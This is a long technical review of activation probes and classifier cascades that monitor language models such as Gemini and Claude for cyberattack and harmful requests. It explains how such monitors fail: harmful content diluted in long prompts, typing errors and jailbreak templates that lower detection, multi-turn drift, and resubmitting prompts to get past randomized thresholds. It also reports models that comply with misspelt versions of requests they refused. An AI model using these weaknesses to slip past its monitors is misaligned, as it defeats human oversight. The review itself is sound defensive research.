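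Whether this takes too much compute depends on how often a developer trains probes. The factor applies only to training, and the finished probe takes the same compute to run. A developer who has settled on a design could well accept the extra compute, but trying 100 seeds for each of many designs would multiply it. The two approaches also have similar error rates, with the selected probe's 2.64% only 0.26 points higher. The comparison may not use exactly the same test prompts, since the long-trained probe's FPR of 1.17% does not correspond to any whole number of false alarms in 812.

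### An automated search for designs

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, Google's program-rewriting system, to look for probe designs that no researcher had thought of. They gave it a short program for an attention probe, and it generated and tested about 2,500 variants.

It arrived at the maximum by itself. An early design is MultiMax with one addition: the probe learns how much each head's maximum should count instead of simply adding them up. The final design is more elaborate. Let h_t be the activation of token t after a small network has processed it, and let P and G be two learned matrices. The probe computes

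V_t = (P h_t) × softplus(G h_t)

entry by entry, where softplus(u) = ln(1 + e^u) is always positive and works as a gate that can turn each value up or down. For each entry, the probe then takes both the highest value and the lowest value (with its sign reversed) over all tokens, and the final score is a weighted sum of these. Extra penalties during training keep the weights small and push the rows or columns of P to point in different directions, so that the probe does not learn the same feature several times.

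Each variant trained on short prompts, but AlphaEvolve judged it by the largest of these numbers:

- 200 × the FPR on ordinary short prompts
- 40 × the FPR on long prompts
- 6.7 × the FPR on harmless security questions
- 4 × the FNR on short attacks
- 4 × the FNR on long attacks

At the error rates of softmax attention in the main results, the last number is 3.5 and the others are at most 0.7. Since only the largest number counts, a variant of such a probe could improve its score only by catching more long attacks. The search therefore strongly favored probes that were better at exactly the problem the test measures. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether harmless long prompts also counted, but long attacks counted in both versions.

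The researchers later retrained the two designs on the final set of short prompts, so no long prompt influenced the weights of the reported probes. They also argue against contamination by citing the designs' success on another model. This is weak evidence, because plain softmax attention did equally well on that model and still misses most long attacks. The main evidence that a probe can learn from short prompts and work on long ones therefore comes from the attention windows, which did not come from the search.

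The gain was also smaller than it looked during the search, when AlphaEvolve appeared to close about half of the gap between the original probe and a perfect one. In the main results, the error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, or by 28%. Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the apparent progress to lucky seeds, since a search that tries thousands of programs will find some that score well by chance. They reduced this effect by training each variant from several seeds. They advise starting with small runs and watching measures that the search does not optimise.

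### Seeds and designs

Choosing the seed with the lowest validation error instead of the median one reduced test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across ten designs, but by only 0.3 points for a typical design. The choice of design made a larger difference. With median seeds, error was 2.5% for the best design and 6.4% for the linear probe with a mean. Kramár and colleagues point out that this gap is 13 times the typical gain from choosing a seed, and recommend working on the design first.

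The factor of 13 compares the best design with one that misses nearly all long attacks, so it holds only for a developer who starts from a very weak design. It also uses the smaller of the two figures for the gain from seeds. With the average of 0.8 points, the factor is about 5. The median errors of the four best designs range only from 2.7% to 3.1% (the appendix gives 2.7% for the best one, not 2.5%), so among these designs the seed matters about as much as the design.

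The most surprising result is that the best of softmax attention's 100 seeds had an error of 1.8%, lower than any probe the researchers chose. The seed they chose for softmax attention had an error of 3.5%. A probe that misses 88% of long attacks could hardly reach 1.8%, because those misses alone add 1.5 points to its error. Some seeds have therefore probably learned, from short prompts alone, to focus sharply enough for long ones. Short validation prompts cannot identify these seeds, because all 100 seeds may do equally well on them.

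If this is right, a developer could get much of the benefit of long training data with far less compute by training probes on short prompts and using some long ones to choose the seed. Scoring a long prompt with 100 probes takes one pass through the language model and 100 small calculations, with no gradient steps. Kramár and colleagues did not try choosing the seed this way.

### How certain the ranking is

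To compare two designs, the researchers simulated repeating the whole procedure. They drew 100 seeds at random from each design's results, allowing repeats, and kept the seed with the lowest validation error for each design. They then recorded which design's seed had the lower test error. Over many repetitions, the selected design always beat both linear probes. It beat softmax attention more than 99.6% of the time and MultiMax more than 99.9% of the time. It beat the final AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time and the probe trained with windows and used with the maximum 48% of the time, so these three are effectively tied.

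The simulation uses the same test prompts every time, so it accounts for chance variation from seeds but not from the choice of prompts. The error bars for probes have the same limitation. If the researchers' formula for language models is applied to the selected probe, using the sample sizes implied by its published rates, the 95% margin is about 0.4 percentage points on either side of 2.64%. The leading probes differ by less than this margin. About 70% of the variance comes from the 812 harmless long prompts, where each false alarm has a large effect on the total.

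The researchers picked the selected probe's design after seeing the test results, and preferred it to the version used with the maximum because its error bars were narrower. This introduces another small bias, because a design chosen this way tends to look slightly better on that test than it would on new data. But neither this bias nor the small sample can explain the difference between missing 3% of long attacks and missing 88%.

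### The same designs without a shift

In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues trained the designs on activations from the open model Gemma 2 9B, using public datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The datasets cover subjects such as ethical judgements, true and false answers, and news topics. The text mentions 12 datasets, but the table lists 9. Each test uses texts from the same dataset as the training texts, so there is no shift to longer inputs.

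| Design | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 0.983 |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 0.983 |
| MultiMax | 0.979 |
| Attention windows | 0.979 |
| Logistic regression | 0.951 |
| Linear, mean | 0.815 |

Softmax attention does as well as any other design here. This supports the view that windows and maxima help specifically with long inputs and do not improve probes in general.

In the last two rows, logistic regression, whose figures come from the earlier study, did much better than the researchers' own linear probe, although both are linear classifiers. The researchers attribute the gap to having tuned their training settings for probes with at least ten times as many weights. They used the same kind of linear probe as a baseline in the cyberattack test, so its results there may understate what a linear probe can do. Poor training might explain some of its 63% miss rate on multi-turn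 attacks, but it is less likely to explain the 99% miss rate on long attacks, which dilution predicts for any probe that takes a mean.

The linear EMA probe has the same handicap and, unlike Anthropic's version, averages raw scores. It also lacks the small network that the other designs apply to each token before pooling. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* suggests that the position of such a network matters, since applying it before pooling instead of after raised the AUROC of max pooling by 0.7 to 5.7 points, though it changed that of mean pooling by at most 0.2. The EMA probe's 75% false-alarm rate on harmless security conversations is therefore a poor guide to how a well-trained version would perform.

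### Later tests of the same ideas

Outside researchers cannot repeat the main experiment exactly because Gemini's activations are not public. Later studies have used the same probe designs on open models, with much shorter texts. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) rebuilt MultiMax for Qwen3.5-9B and trained it to find personal data hidden in documents of 2,048 tokens. It classified all 100 test documents correctly, while a small neural network applied to the mean activation got 72 right.

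This agrees with the Gemini results on where mean pooling fails, but it is a much easier test. The training documents were as long as the test documents, so MultiMax did not have to generalise to a new length. MultiMax also used a middle layer while the other probe used the last one, so pooling may not explain the whole difference. With only 100 documents, a perfect result is still compatible with a true error rate of 3%.

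In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained attention, MultiMax and mean probes on three open models and tested them on datasets left out of training. They did not vary prompt length, so their results are relevant to new kinds of attack but don't show how the probes handle long inputs.

Classifiers that read text also miss more unsafe content when it is diluted, which suggests that dilution is a general problem. *LongGuard* (2026) examined guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Adding harmless filler to unsafe texts reduced the share that the guard models recognised from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. With the unsafe content repeated to fill the same length, the share at 32,000 tokens was 42 percentage points higher. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, and the rest from length itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite,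 the smallest language model in the Gemini study, similarly missed 55% of long attacks. Replacing a probe with a language model does not solve the problem unless that model handles long inputs well.

For shifts other than length, the pooling rule seems to matter much less. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations and tested them on a different dataset. Every probe's detection score fell by 0.20 to 0.28. The attention probe scored slightly higher than the mean-pooling probe on the original data (0.996 against 0.993) and slightly lower on the new data (0.755 against 0.774).

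## Typing errors, long conversations and where the probe reads

People barely notice most typing errors, and language models usually handle them too, but probes can be more fragile. David and colleagues at the security company Zenity cite an earlier estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing errors or faulty grammar. They measured how such errors change activations and how much this harms probes that detect malicious prompts.

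### How far the effect of an error reaches

Researchers took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced single letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. They then compared the activations of the original and altered prompts in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the misspelt token, the activation vector kept about the same length, but its direction changed by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer.

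A vector of length R that turns by an angle θ moves a distance of 2R sin(θ/2), which is 0.85R for 50 degrees. A linear probe's logit can change by at most this distance times the length of its weight vector w. The actual change is usually much smaller, because movement at right angles to w does not affect the logit.

A large turn at that point is unsurprising, since the misspelling replaces one token with another. Later tokens stay the same, so the error reaches their activations only through attention. In Llama, the turn fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, and the other two models showed a similar pattern.

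For a probe that reads only the end of a message, the harm therefore depends on how close the error is to the end. These are the average turns at that position in Llama's last layer:

| Change | Distance from the end | Turn at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Full stop instead of question mark | 1 token | 7.9° |
| Slash instead of question mark | 1 token | 26.4° |
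| A different prompt altogether | – | 34.6° |

The turn of 43 to 56 degrees occurs at the misspelt token, although the paper's discussion wrongly places it at the end of the message. In short messages, the turn at the end can be nearly as large because every word is near the end. Errors in a question about the capital of France turned the last activation by 44 degrees, although Llama still answered "Paris". Errors also add up, and after a second one the disturbance was 1.8 to 2 times what the first alone had caused.

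### Why AUROC hides the damage

David and colleagues tested probes on Llama only. They altered each test prompt with up to five edits near its end: a full stop for a question mark, a wrong letter in the last word, another in an earlier word, a capital letter typed too early, and an added or missing final full stop. On average, 3.3 edits applied to a prompt. A linear probe that had trained on unaltered text and read the end of the message gave these results:

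| | Original text | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.9925 |
| Detection rate at 1% FPR | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Detection rate at 5% FPR | 99.5% | 96.7% |

At an FPR of 1%, the share of malicious prompts that the probe misses rises from 2.6% to 14.6%, while the AUROC hardly moves. The AUROC is the average detection rate over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, so the range below 5% makes up only a twentieth of it. If detection falls by 12 points across the first percent of that range, and the loss then shrinks evenly to 2.8 points at 5%, the AUROC falls by

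0.01 × 0.12 + 0.04 × 0.074 = 0.0042

which accounts for most of the measured drop of 0.0055.

Typing errors can also make the probe miss an individual prompt while barely changing that prompt's contribution to the AUROC. Suppose a malicious prompt scores above 99.9% of harmless prompts without errors, but above only 98% with them. Its contribution to the AUROC falls from 0.999 to 0.98, but the probe no longer catches it at an FPR of 1%. The median change in the malicious prompts' scores was zero, but for one in twenty the predicted probability fell by 0.49 or more.

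Resetting the threshold doesn't help, because the 85.4% is already based on a threshold that allows exactly 1% false alarms on the altered text. The typing errors have changed the order of the scores near the threshold.

### Reading more than one token

A more powerful classifier does not help either if it reads the same activation. With a small neural network (MLP) at the end of the message, detection fell by 12.5 points, about as much as with the linear probe. Reading more tokens helped. The table shows the change in detection rate at an FPR of 1%, in percentage points, for the errors near the end and for a harsher test with a wrong letter in every second word.

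| Probe | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, end of message | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| MLP, mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

When the errors are close together, they don't affect most tokens in a longer message, and the pooled score hardly changes. Errors in every second word affect all the tokens. David and colleagues attribute the MLP's large loss to averaging, which gives the worst affected tokens as much weight as the rest, whereas attention and the maximum can base the score on other tokens.

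This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the probe that averages the last 16 tokens also weights them equally but lost only 4.5 points. That probe is linear and covers fewer tokens, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these differences. The probe also trails attention and MultiMax by less than the variation between rounds of cross-validation. The last-token probe did better on this test than on the one with errors near the end, probably because this test doesn't change the final punctuation.

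Few people misspell every second word, and errors this heavy affect the language model as well as the probe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared 594 pairs of answers from the three models to original and altered prompts, and judged that the model had understood the same request in 94.6% of pairs. The answers were equivalent in 82% to 96% of pairs with errors near the end of the prompt, but in only 50% to 76% of pairs with errors in every second word, depending on the model and type of prompt. In 15 of the 294 pairs with malicious prompts, mostly those with the heavier errors, the model refused the original request but complied with the misspelt one. Heavy errors can thus weaken the probe and the model's own safeguards at the same time.

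### Training on altered text or reading after a suffix

A developer who wants to keep a last-token probe can train it on text with errors. David and colleagues applied a random selection of edits to every training prompt, then tested the probe on the fixed set of five edits. This reduced the loss in detection from 12 points to 3.7 without lowering detection on unaltered text. Some errors remained difficult even though they occurred in training. When a slash replaced the final full stop, the probe detected 93.8% of malicious prompts, no more than with all five test edits together.

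Their other remedy is to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and have the probe read the last token of this suffix, where the effect of the errors has mostly faded. Language models store intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache. The system can therefore process the suffix, take the reading, remove the suffix from the cache and let the model answer the original message. The developer has to retrain the probe on activations from the new position.

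| Last-token probe | Original text | With errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| Trained on altered text | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| Read after a suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 |

Detection also improved on the original text, perhaps because a fixed ending reduces other accidental variation where the probe reads. The suffix should go in a separate system message, because the errors rotated the final activation about twice as far when the researchers put the same text inside the user's message.

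The time the suffix adds depends on prompt length and on how many requests the hardware processes together. For a single request on an A100 graphics processor, the suffix took less than 4 milliseconds. For 32 simultaneous requests, it added 71 milliseconds (35%) with prompts of about 75 tokens and 135 milliseconds (3%) with prompts of about 1,530 tokens. The suffix also takes 3.75 MB of memory per request. Attention and MultiMax probes lost only 0.5 points without any suffix, so the method mainly suits developers who already run a last-token probe. The published suffix results do not cover errors in every second word.

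On datasets left out of training, the suffix raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.5% and detection at an FPR of 1% from 38.9% to 47.2%. But it did not make the probe more robust to typing errors on those datasets. With errors, the probe lost an average of 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 without it. Both averages include datasets on which the probe detects so little that errors can hardly make it worse. On the two datasets where the ordinary probe worked best, it lost 8 and 11 points. The evidence that the suffix repairs nearly all the damage from typing errors therefore covers only prompts from the same sources as the training data.

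All these probe results come from one layer of one model. The set of edits is also artificial, since nobody has measured how often real users make all of these mistakes in one message. Some errors change how the tokenizer splits a word, and the probe tests do not separate this effect from others. A developer can estimate how much typing errors degrade the probe on real traffic by correcting the spelling in a sample of messages and comparing the probe's scores before and after.

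### What the last tokens encode

Moving the reading position can also change which property a probe measures. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of a user's instruction with those at the last of the fixed markers that follow it in the chat format. In three models, they studied harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last marker grouped mainly by whether the model refused.

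A probe at the later position may therefore do well on ordinary data by detecting an upcoming refusal. It would then miss jailbreaks that suppress the refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks do this while the signs of harm remain in the activations. The earlier position also has an accidental cue, the token that ends the instruction. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), this token explained the readings of a harmfulness direction at that position in 71 of 75 training runs.

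Last-token probes can also miss a harmful request because of the text around it. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained such probes for three models on plain harmful and harmless prompts. The probes detected about 95% of new harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. They also flagged 23% to 36% of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Making the probe 16 times as wide helped slightly with two models and reduced detection with the third.

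Doda could locate the original wording of the request in 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks. In all 279, the same probe gave a high score to at least one token of the request. The highest token score was just as high in harmless prompts, so this is little evidence that signs of harm were visible earlier and had faded by the end. For Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 in both the missed requests and the harmless questions, and a detector using that score flagged every jailbreak and every harmless question. The probe was trained only on final tokens, so its scores at other positions mean little.

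A method that trains on all the user's tokens gives better evidence. Doda reduced each activation to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Each describes a text as a sequence that switches between two states with different typical activations. For a new text of T tokens, the score is

s = [log p_harmful − log p_harmless] / T

where each p is the probability density that one of the models assigns to the whole sequence. This method detected 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless questions. It trained on the same plain prompts as the probes, so the improvement did not require examples of jailbreaks. The false positive rates are still too high for a monitor, and Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool.

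The last token can still be the better choice on some data. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), it outperformed the mean over all tokens in three models. For an 8B Llama, the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that are harmful, was 86.3 with the last token and 84.1 with the mean. Adding 50 tokens of harmless text after the prompt lowered the score by 1.3 points, and adding 200 lowered it by 4.8. That detector was not trained with the added text, so the result does not carry over directly to a fixed suffix, but it is a reason to keep a suffix short.

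### How directions change over a conversation

The effect of a typing error fades within a few tokens, but a conversation can have a lasting effect on the activations that follow. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and fitted a linear classifier to the activations at the answer, so that true answers got higher logits than false ones. They then put conversations before the questions and measured

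margin = Σ [z(true answer) − z(false answer)]

where the sum covers all questions in a set. A negative margin means that, on the whole, false answers score higher than true ones. Moving the threshold cannot correct such a reversal.

In one short prompt, the user declared an "opposite day" on which the model should give wrong answers, and after a few examples the classifier's margin was negative. The researchers suspected that the classifier measured which answer was appropriate instead of which was true, so they added opposite-day prompts to its training data.

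The new classifier still failed after other conversations, including one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. A developer who used only general questions to check a probe after a long conversation could therefore miss the failure.

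The model's own answers also changed: its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0% after that conversation. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the activations follow the role the model is playing, and several results support this. When the conversation was an argument between two characters, the margin changed sign with the speaker. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. When the user finally asked for a review of the chakra answers and the model criticised them, the margin partly recovered. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12B model, and the 4B model showed little change.

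The study covers only a few conversations, some deliberately extreme, and does not test probes for harmful requests. Other subjects may cause less change. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked activations in three models over many turns, along a direction related to the model's usual assistant character. They drifted most often in therapy and philosophy conversations and generally remained stable in coding conversations. A probe for cyberattacks may therefore encounter less drift than one that monitors emotional conversations.

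### Probes trained on single messages

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, computed two harmfulness directions in each of three models, one from single messages and one from the final turns of conversations. Each direction was the mean activation on harmful examples minus the mean activation on harmless ones. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart in later turns, but often along a different direction from the single-message one.

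This could explain why a probe trained on single messages fails in conversations even though the activations contain more evidence of harm. If the two groups of final turns differ on average by a vector δ, a probe whose weight vector has length 1 separates their mean scores by

w·δ = |δ| cos φ

where φ is the angle between w and δ. At 80 degrees, only 17% of the separation remains. Retraining on conversations can turn w towards δ, whereas a new threshold leaves the angle as it is.

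Husieva and Alvarez got the best separation when the model had the full conversation. Removing the history or merging it into one message generally reduced the separation. A direction found with one attack method also worked less well on others, so a training set needs several kinds of malicious conversation. Their test used only 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals, and the study does not establish that the change in direction causes probes to fail. Later messages may be easier to classify simply because they state the harmful purpose more openly.

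More context does not help every detector. Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector built for single prompts that reads gradients instead of activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each user message separately and taking the highest score worked better than scoring the whole history. With Qwen2.5-7B, scoring the whole history worked best, but the detector did little better than chance.

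The detector's AUROC was 0.98 when the harmless test examples were synthetic chats and 0.76 when they were real ones. The synthetic chats were short and polite, so they differed from the attacks in length and tone as well as harmfulness. A developer who tests a probe on invented harmless conversations could overestimate its performance for the same reason.

*NeuroFilter* (2026) proposes probing the change in activations from one turn to the next, since each message may look harmless even when the whole conversation does not. If a_t is the activation after turn t, the probe's input is a_t − a_(t−1). Anything that stays constant during the conversation, such as its general subject, cancels out. But an attacker who proceeds in small steps produces small differences, so a monitor would probably have to combine them over several turns.

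Training on whole conversations is the more direct remedy, and the Gemini probes were trained on very few. A few examples of one kind are unlikely to be enough. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to their training data, but reversals still occurred in the conversations about consciousness and chakras. A developer should therefore also test the probe on types of conversation left out of training.

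## Watching responses as they are written and passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A monitor can check the model's response as well as the user's message. This helps when the message looks innocent, for example because the user has replaced the names of chemicals with names of foods. The response may then look innocent too, unless the monitor reads the two together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call a classifier that reads both together an "exchange classifier", and their probe for Claude is one. Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes only on inputs.

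Services usually stream a response, sending it to the user while the model is still writing it. A monitor that scored only the finished response would either delay the whole response or flag it after the user had received it. The probe therefore has to score the response after every token, so that the service can stop it partway.

### One label for a whole exchange

The training data makes this difficult, because each exchange has a single label that covers all of it. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same 200 tokens of general chemistry. One goes on to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the other turns to the history of fertiliser. If a developer trains the probe on every token with the label of its exchange, the activations from the shared opening occur once with the label 1 and once with the label 0. The combined loss for a token in the opening is

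−log p − log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5. The probe thus learns to give general chemistry a 50% probability of harm, although nothing in the opening is harmful. In real traffic, where nearly all such conversations stay harmless, this would cause many false alarms.

### Averaging scores and weighting the loss

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues change the training in two ways. They average the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens:

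z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If one stray token scores 8 and its neighbours score −2, the average rises only to about −1.4. If a harmful passage scores 8 throughout, the average climbs to 8, passing 0 only at the fourth token. Averaging delays alarms slightly, so the user may receive a few more words before the response stops.

They also give each position t its own weight in the loss:

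loss = Σ w_t ℓ_t, with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

Here ℓ_t is the ordinary cross-entropy loss at position t, and both sums run over all positions with a full window of 16 tokens. A very small constant τ puts all the weight on the position with the highest score, and a very large one weights all positions equally. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use τ = 1.

The table shows the calculation for an invented exchange with five positions. The exponentials of the five scores add up to 23.0, and the last exponential is 20.1, so the last position has a weight of 20.1/23.0, or 0.873.

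| Position | Averaged score | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if the exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.006 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.118 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.873 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Plain average | | | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.10 | 2.82 |

If the exchange is harmful, the plain average heavily penalises the low scores on the first three tokens, so training would push them up. The weighted loss is close to zero, so they can stay low. If the exchange is harmless, the two high scores at the end make the weighted loss three times the plain average. The weighted loss suits streaming, where a single alarm stops the rest of the response.

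Weights based on the score's absolute value would not work, because they would favour position 1, where the probe is most confident that the text is harmless.

The weights add up to 1, so positions with negative scores get negligible weight only if another position scores much higher. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues leave out this condition when they explain the method. If all the scores are negative, most of the weight goes to the positions with the least negative ones. This is useful because a harmful exchange that the probe misses completely still produces a large loss. But the highest score in that exchange may belong to an alarming word in a harmless opening, and training then raises the score of the wrong passage. Training on harmless exchanges that contain the same word has to correct this.

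In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window because it needs only one stored number. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did not try the moving average in training, and they do not give its rate α. An α of about 0.12 gives the scores an average age of 7.5 tokens, the same as in a 16-token window. The α of 0.5 in Anthropic's 2025 study gives an average age of one token, so a developer who copied it would smooth the scores far less than in training.

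The labels were probabilities from a large classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, the same model whose activations the probe reads. Yes-or-no labels worked about as well, so a developer without such a classifier can still use the method.

### Testing the training method

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran an ablation, testing the method with parts left out. They used the same set of about 7,000 attack conversations as in their comparison of layers, and set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The most attacks succeeded when the probe used neither averaging nor weighting, fewer when it used one of them, and the fewest when it used both. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, removing either averaging or weighting from the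 full method roughly triples the attack success rate.

Performance improved as the window grew to about 16 tokens but got worse with much longer windows, which dilute short harmful passages.

Another way to train for streaming is to use the highest probability so far as the prediction at each position. This matches deployment, because the service cannot undo an alarm once it has stopped the response. But it makes training harder, just as max pooling does. Anthropic's researchers also tried a version that starts with ordinary predictions and gradually shifts to the maximum, but the weighted loss did better than both.

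Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cut all exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so their ablations do not show how the method performs on much longer exchanges. In the Gemini study, probes with similar miss rates on short attacks had very different miss rates on prompts near a million tokens.

They also counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm anywhere in the response, even at the last token, when the user would already have received almost all of it. They acknowledge that this may underestimate how many attacks succeed. A developer who tests a streaming probe should therefore record where the first alarm occurs and how much harmful information comes before it.

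### Cascades with one threshold

A probe that stops a response by itself needs a high threshold to avoid false alarms. In a cascade, the probe's alarm only makes a larger classifier check the response, so the threshold can be much lower. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in 2025 that probes work well in this role.

The average cost of checking an exchange is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap classifier, c₂ is the cost of the larger one, and e is the share of exchanges that the cheap classifier passes on. Before Anthropic used a probe for screening, it used a small language model that cost about a third as much as the larger classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the small model accounted for 77% of it. Most of the money thus went on screening harmless exchanges. A probe makes c₁ almost zero.

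The two stages' flagging rates multiply. Suppose the probe sends 98% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones to the larger classifier, which flags 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The cascade then detects 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, of harmful exchanges and wrongly stops 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, of harmless ones.

### Deferring only the uncertain prompts: Gemini

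Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, t₀ and t₁, on the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if it scores at or below t₀ and as harmful if it scores at or above t₁. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies prompts that score in between.

Such a cascade can make fewer errors than either of its parts. In this invented example, the probe alone uses a threshold of 0, and the cascade uses thresholds of −1 and 1:

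| Probe's score | True label | Probe alone | Language model alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | Harmless | Correct | False alarm | Correct (probe) |
| −3 | Harmless | Correct | Correct | Correct (probe) |
| −0.5 | Harmful | Missed | Correct | Correct (language model) |
| 0.4 | Harmless | False alarm | Correct | Correct (language model) |
| 3 | Harmful | Correct | Correct | Correct (probe) |
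| 7 | Harmful | Correct | Missed | Correct (probe) |

The probe and the language model each make two errors, while the cascade makes none and sends only a third of the prompts to the language model. This works because the prompts the probe gets wrong have probe scores near its threshold, and the prompts the language model gets wrong don't. The real classifiers also have different strengths. The selected Gemini probe misses 2.4% of the known jailbreaks and Flash misses 8.7%, but Flash misses half as many multi-turn attacks as the probe does.

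The simplest way to choose the thresholds is to place them at equal distances on either side of the probe's usual threshold. Kramár and colleagues use a better method because their error measure weights false alarms and missed attacks differently. They start by sending every prompt to the language model, then reassign prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range. In the table, reassigning the lowest-scoring prompt saves a call to the language model and removes an error. Reassigning the second-lowest saves another call without changing the errors, and reassigning the third-lowest adds an error. The method always takes the step, from either end, that adds the least error per call saved.

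A developer whose budget falls between the costs of two threshold pairs can use one pair for a random share of the prompts and the other for the rest, but an attacker can then resubmit a prompt until it is assigned the pair that lets it through. Achieving the lowest error never requires such a mixture, because the mixture's error is an average of the two pairs' errors and cannot be lower than both.

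On the test data, the best cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). The selection of prompts is essential to this result. If the probe sent a random 8% of prompts to Flash, the expected error would be

0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%

which is hardly better than the probe alone. Flash was also a better partner than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

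The paper gives inconsistent figures for the cascade's cost. Its main comparison chart and the appendix on error bars give the share of prompts deferred as 8%, while another appendix gives about 3% for the same cascade. If deferred prompts are of average length, the cascade would cost 8% or 3% as much as running Flash on everything. The introduction puts the cost of a cascade that beats Flash at about one fiftieth, or 2%. That figure could refer to a cheaper cascade that still beats Flash without having the lowest error, but this wouldn't explain the difference between 8% and 3%, since both describe the same cascade.

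The improvement over Flash is also uncertain. The error bars of most cascades overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution in ranking them. They say they set the thresholds on validation data, but also that the published results come from trying different thresholds and plotting the error on the test data. They consider this harmless because they vary only one parameter. However, a setting chosen because it has the lowest error on a noisy curve tends to do worse on new data. The evidence for a large saving is therefore stronger than the evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash.

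### Combining both scores: Claude

Anthropic's system uses one threshold for the probe, and a larger classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchanges above it. The larger classifier does not decide alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combine both raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 4 and the classifier gives it −6, the combined score is −0.5. With a final threshold of 0, the response would continue because its score is below the threshold. If the probe's score were 10 instead, the classifier's score would have to be below −12.2 for the response to continue. Unlike the Gemini cascade, this system never stops a response on the probe's score alone.

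Keeping the probe's score makes sense if the two classifiers make different errors. Suppose each score equals the correct value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of

√((1 + ρ)/2)

Averaging the scores of two equally accurate classifiers multiplies the standard deviation of the error by 0.97 if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and by 0.87 if the correlation is 0.5. A second classifier therefore adds almost nothing unless its errors differ from the first one's.

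Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how different classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The Haiku classifier's ranking agreed more with that of a smaller separate classifier than with the probe's. All three were trained on the same kind of data, but the two separate classifiers are language models that take the text as input, while the probe takes the activations of the model it guards. This difference in input could plausibly explain the result, though the study does not test it.

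The results of combining classifiers are better evidence than lower agreement, which random noise in the probe's scores would also cause. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let fewer attacks succeed than either did alone. They also let fewer succeed than the two separate classifiers did together, even though the second separate classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe.

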